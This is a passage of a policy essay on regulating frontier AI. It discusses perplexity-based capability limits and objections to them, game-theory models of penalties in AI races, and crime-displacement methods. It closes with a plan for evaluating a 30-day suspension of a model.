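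Companies worry about leaks. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a spokesman for the industry group NetChoice says audits and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. Government evaluators would also learn things that intelligence agencies want to know. Companies and foreign customers would find it easier to trust SAFE's embedded staff if the law forbade those staff to pass on anything unrelated to safety.

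### Choosing what to limit

An enforcer also needs a measure of how capable a model is. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

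Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

N is the number of words in the test, and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came at position i. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better. (In practice, models predict pieces of words, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how each model divides the text.)

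The measure is cheap and gives a single number, which developers can track during training. Unlike a count of computing operations, it would also reflect many improvements in training methods.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Through reinforcement learning, a model can learn to write better programs or find more software flaws without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore leave dangerous abilities growing as before.

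It is also unclear where human ability would lie on this scale. In 2022 Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than a fairly small language model of the GPT-3 family, although the model was far behind people at most useful work.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can rank two models but cannot show how much better one is. A rise in score from 80 to 85 per cent might be trivial, or it might mean that the model can now complete a real attack. The SAFE AI draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but that rate is hard to define on a scale that only ranks models.

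Amodei's outline partly avoids this problem by suggesting a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. A date is easy to check, but officials would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to wait. A regulator could use perplexity or the number of training operations as an easily measured signal of which models to examine, and base any restriction on direct tests of the ability it fears, such as breaking into a network. A developer whose model was flagged by mistake would then face an examination but would not lose the product.

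### When penalties for unsafe developers overshoot

The Anh Han and his co-authors have used evolutionary game theory to study when penalties make an AI race safer. In their models, developers tend to copy strategies that earn more. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2020) describes two developers racing for a large prize. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability r it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

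When the prize is large compared with other costs, two careless developers do better on average than two careful ones if

r < 1 − 1/s

Careful behaviour tends to spread without intervention only if

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but each is tempted to rush, so a penalty can help. Above 78 per cent, developers have enough reason to be careful anyway. Below 33 per cent, a penalty is overregulation in the model because it slows work whose expected gains exceed its losses.

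*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a 2021 follow-up, modelled careful developers who could slow down a careless rival by giving up some of their own speed. This helped when the risk was in the middle range but reduced useful innovation when the risk was low. Rewards that sped up careful developers did not have this drawback. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape From Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to promise to be careful and penalised only those who broke the promise. Developers could then keep working fast where the risk was low.

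The figure of 33 per cent should not guide policy, because these calculations count only what developers gain and lose. Suppose a disaster also costs outsiders h times the value of the prize. Carelessness is then worthwhile for society only if

r < (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h)

The threshold falls from 33 to about 3 per cent when h is 10, so the right penalty depends on a risk that regulators know only roughly. The same rule can be too strict for a harmless model and too weak for a dangerous one.

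Promises help in Han's model because breaking one brings a penalty. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September has no penalty for breaking it.

### What crime prevention shows about displacement

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because a lock or a camera may only send a burglar to the next street. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, published in 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations, and the opposite effect, in which crime also fell outside the target, appeared in 27 per cent. In 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the two, displacement tended to be smaller than the direct reduction in crime.

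Researchers in this field often use a weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of crimes in the target area, B the number in places where offenders might go instead, and C the number in an unaffected comparison area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. If crime in the target area has fallen relative to the comparison area, a quotient between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than was prevented, and a quotient below −1 means that more moved than was prevented. A positive quotient means that crime also fell in the places where offenders might have gone.

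The same method could be used for AI. Suppose a government suspends one model and monthly reports of misuse fall from 100 to 50 for that model, rise from 200 to 280 for its substitutes, and rise from 400 to 500 for unrelated online services. Misuse was growing by a quarter everywhere, so the suspension did not cause all of the substitutes' increase. Dividing each figure by the one for unrelated services in the same month corrects for this growth. The quotient is then (0.56 − 0.50) / (0.10 − 0.25) = −0.4, which means displacement cancelled 40 per cent of the reduction in misuse of the suspended model, even though the substitutes gained more reports than that model lost. Evaluators should weight the reports by severity, because a move to a more dangerous substitute can undo the benefit of a limit even when most misuse stops.

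The crime research makes partial displacement a sensible starting assumption, but it can't show how much to expect with AI. A burglar has to travel and learn a new area, whereas someone who wants help with an attack can open another chatbot in seconds. Most crime evaluations also looked for displacement only near the target, so they could have missed offenders who moved further away.

### A plan for evaluating a 30-day suspension

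In a hypothetical case, testers find that people can easily bypass a new model's safeguards and use it to attack company networks. The regulator suspends public access to the model for 30 days while the developer repairs the safeguards, but older models stay available. On the first day, before anyone can see the effects of the suspension, the regulator gives an independent evaluator a dated statement of its aims, the harms it expects and the results that would count as failure. The regulator can keep attack methods secret until the repair is finished.

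A comparison group is easiest to create if the regulator plans for one. Suppose 400 hospitals, water companies and other vetted organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software, but the regulator is willing to exempt only 200 of them from the suspension. If it chose the 200 by lottery, any later difference between the two groups would be due to the suspension or to chance. If organisations normally take 10 days to repair a serious flaw, with a standard deviation of 8 days, groups of 200 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a delay of a little over two days.

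There is no such control group for members of the public whose access was suspended, but a difference-in-differences study could compare the model's former users with people who had always used other models, after checking that the two groups had followed similar trends for at least two months beforehand. Hua used a similar design to study the June shutdown, counting merged code changes. A better study would also record how long tasks took and how many errors people found later.

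| Question | Data | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer repaired the safeguards? | Repeated tests by the independent evaluator | Lift the order within a day of a pass |
| Do other models offer the same ability? | The same tests on rival and open-weight models | Lift the order if a widely available model matches it, unless the regulator can restrict that model too |
| Are defenders losing too much? | Repair times in the two lottery groups | Exempt all 400 if the delay exceeds three days |
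| Where has use gone? | Daily traffic by provider and country; downloads of open-weight models; use of foreign addresses | Reconsider the order if the severity-weighted WDQ falls below −1 |
| Have people merely waited? | Misuse attempts in the 30 days after access returns | Count any rebound against the gain |
| Who has gained power? | Market shares; dates of requests for exemptions and of decisions | Publish both within 60 days |

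The evaluator would look at the figures only on days 10 and 20. If officials checked every day and could stop whenever the numbers suited them, they would eventually find a chance result that supported what they wanted to do. The order should still end whenever a repair succeeds.

Thirty days is too short to measure the order's effect on rare disasters. If criminals used the model in eight serious break-ins in a normal month, a month with four or fewer would occur by chance about one time in ten, so a fall to four would be weak evidence that the order worked. The evaluator should therefore rely more on frequent events, such as attempts to misuse the substitutes, and on direct tests of what those substitutes can do. Finding no clear effect on break-ins would not prove that the order was useless.

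The order would lapse on day 30 unless a panel outside the regulator had received written reasons and voted to extend it. The evaluator would publish a first report by day 90 and a second after a year. The second report would examine whether foreign customers had signed contracts with other suppliers, because large organisations are slow to switch.
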